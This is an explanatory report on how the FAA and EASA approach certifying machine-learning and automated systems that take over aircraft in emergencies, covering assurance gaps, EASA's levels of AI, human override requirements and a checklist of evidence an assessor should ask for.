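Engineers build conventional flight software from the top down. A requirement for the aircraft, such as staying above stall speed, leads to requirements for the system, then for the software, and finally to lines of code. A reviewer can pick any line, find out why it is there and check that a test covers it.

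Training a neural network breaks this chain. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* gives the example of a large network with thousands of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Engineers cannot trace these weights to any higher requirement. A reviewer can confirm that the code multiplies and adds them correctly without learning what the network will do when two airspeed probes freeze. Engineers also normally list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects, but they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

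Running more tests cannot fill the gap. If a network reads ten measurements, each of which can take 100 values, there are 100¹⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years. Conventional software has just as many combinations, but written rules set where its behaviour is supposed to change, so engineers can test on either side of those points, whereas a network's output may change anywhere. Random testing in flight is no better. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or around 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

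The FAA and NASA are exploring an alternative in which the applicant argues for three properties: the intended behaviour is what the aircraft needs (intent), the system does what its developers intended (correctness), and anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm (innocuity). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to establish for AI. It matters most in an emergency, because conditions may fall outside what the developers planned for.

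Another approach is to add a monitor that can switch to a simpler backup system. The FAA asks why, if the backup can guarantee safe flight, it isn't used all the time. A reasonable answer is that the backup may only be able to hold the aircraft level, while the learned system can also choose an airport and negotiate with air traffic control. Such a backup would be enough for a sensor failure in cruise, but not for a fire, when the aircraft has to land.

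None of these methods is mature. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA grades AI by its relationship with the person using it. The table takes its four broad levels from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators, and its sublevels from Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The examples are illustrations, not EASA's classifications.

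| Level | Role of the software | Example in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts fault data in the background |
| 1A | Assists a person | Highlights a drifting sensor |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Suggests an airport or a checklist |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person who oversees it | Flies a descent that the pilot has ordered |
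| 2B | Collaborates with a person who oversees it | Works out a diversion with the pilot and shares the tasks |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Lands after the pilot stops responding; a button cancels it |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Does the same without a cancel button |

A system that takes over in an emergency changes level. It is at Level 1 while it suggests an airport to a healthy pilot, but if the pilot faints, it may be at Level 3A a minute later. Applicants should therefore assess the system at the highest level it can reach, and assess the change between levels as a separate function.

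### What EASA has proposed

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and was open for comment for three months. It is a general framework and does not by itself change the rules for any particular kind of aircraft.

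According to Halldale, EASA wants to set an initial limit on how critical an AI system's function may be, and to ban safety-related systems from learning during operation. Developers could still train a new version on the ground and introduce it through a controlled update. The ban is sensible for a cockpit system, because a pilot who has practised handovers with one version should not encounter a different one in an emergency.

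The AI Act's rules on human oversight require that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. EASA's summary of its approach adds training, clear responsibility, alerting and recovery, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. A cancel button, for example, would meet the override requirement on paper even if a pilot could not find it in a smoke-filled cockpit. The summary does not give a sequence or a minimum time for transferring authority, so an applicant has to supply both.

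The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. Taken literally, this would rule out any learned system for incapacitated pilots, because the system would have to decide where to land. Regulators already allow Emergency Autoland, a rule-based system, to make that decision. The association has a stronger case against "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can trace, because investigators and engineers need to find out why a takeover went wrong.

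EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation, including the certification specifications for aircraft. It was not on the list of recent work EASA presented in September 2026, so it had probably not appeared by then. Without it, an applicant knows roughly what EASA means by trustworthy AI but not how that will change the specifications' paragraphs on autopilots or system safety. Meanwhile, EASA can apply its guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a novel design.

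Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released the draft third issue of its concept paper on AI. The draft covers advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August. A concept paper is guidance for discussion and does not let anyone certify a system. Halldale quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. This long-range forecast is second-hand, but it suggests that an equivalent of Autoland built with machine learning is not close to approval in Europe.

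### The FAA's roadmap

In its roadmap, the FAA expects existing regulations to be adequate for learned systems, since they already require any equipment to do its job and keep the effects of failures acceptable. However, there is no accepted way yet to show that a learned system meets these requirements. For each project, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in issue papers, and the agency hopes to develop general guidance from these papers once it has seen enough projects.

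The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Each version of a learned system can go through approval before it flies, but a learning system could change after approval, so the FAA treats it as a research matter and gives it lower priority.

The FAA also objects to the idea of an AI "copilot". It argues that software can perform autopilot functions and have some authority over the controls but cannot be a crew member or be accountable for anything. If a pilot thinks of the software as a colleague, they may expect it to fail as a person would, or try to reason with it. As automation takes over a pilot's tasks, responsibility for those tasks moves to the designer. This partly answers the pilots' associations, which fear that their members will be blamed for decisions they could not control.

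Like EASA, the FAA wants to begin with less critical functions. An advisory system that finds a checklist could be certified early, while a learned system that takes control would come near the end. In 2024 the FAA thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

The FAA planned to draft two policy documents by the end of 2024 and to publish position papers on particular uses of AI in early 2026. It is unclear whether the agency has met those dates. Its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026. The main industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the document as a draft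 due on 31 December.

### What an assessor should ask for

The checklist below applies to both rule-based and learned systems unless otherwise noted. An applicant with no good answer on cancellation (item 4) or shared causes (item 5) should not get approval. Weak answers on other items may justify limits on the system's use.

1. **Intended use.** A list of the emergencies the system covers, who may start it and what it must not do. If conscious pilots are likely to use it, the safety calculation has to include them.
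2. **False activations.** The number per flight hour, including those that pilots cancelled. If there have been none, the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the hours flown. A fleet that has flown 500,000 hours without one has shown only that the rate is below about six per million hours.
3. **Missed and late detections.** Results for each cause, such as fainting, hypoxia and smoke, and for a wide range of pilots. The FAA warns that a health monitor may work better for some ethnic groups than for others.
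4. **Cancellation.** Tests in which a pilot cancels at every stage, including just above the runway and wearing gloves and a mask. The applicant should also show that no single fault can both start the system and stop the pilot from cancelling it.
5. **Shared causes.** A map of the system's wiring, power, cooling and sensors, laid over the places where a fire could start and over each step of the smoke checklist.
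6. **Bad data.** Tests with two sensors that agree on a wrong value, with readings that come and go, and with sensors that recover after the system has rejected them.
7. **Release of the controls.** Measurements of how far the aircraft rolls, pitches and changes speed if nobody touches the controls after a disconnection. These should include cases in which the automation was already near its limit.
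8. **Alerts.** Proof that pilots notice and understand the handover message while other alarms are sounding, and a list of the alerts that can suppress it.
9. **Response times.** The full spread of times from the start of the fault, not just the average from the moment of recognition. Pilots who never responded belong in the results.
10. **Simulator trials with smoke and masks.** Results from ordinary line pilots in trials of the kind proposed earlier, with the smallest difference in serious errors that the number of crews could have revealed.
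11. **Refused and false acceptance.** Trials in which nobody accepts control, and in which someone presses the button and then does nothing.
12. **Learned components.** A definition of the conditions they are meant for, evidence that the training data represent them, and results on faults that the developers kept out of training. The applicant should also demonstrate the switch to the backup system with a pilot in the loop.
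13. **Manuals and training.** A list of everything the system cannot do, and a check that pilots remember it some months after training.
14. **Experience in service.** An agreement to report every activation, wanted or not, together with a named person at the manufacturer who has the authority to withdraw a faulty version.
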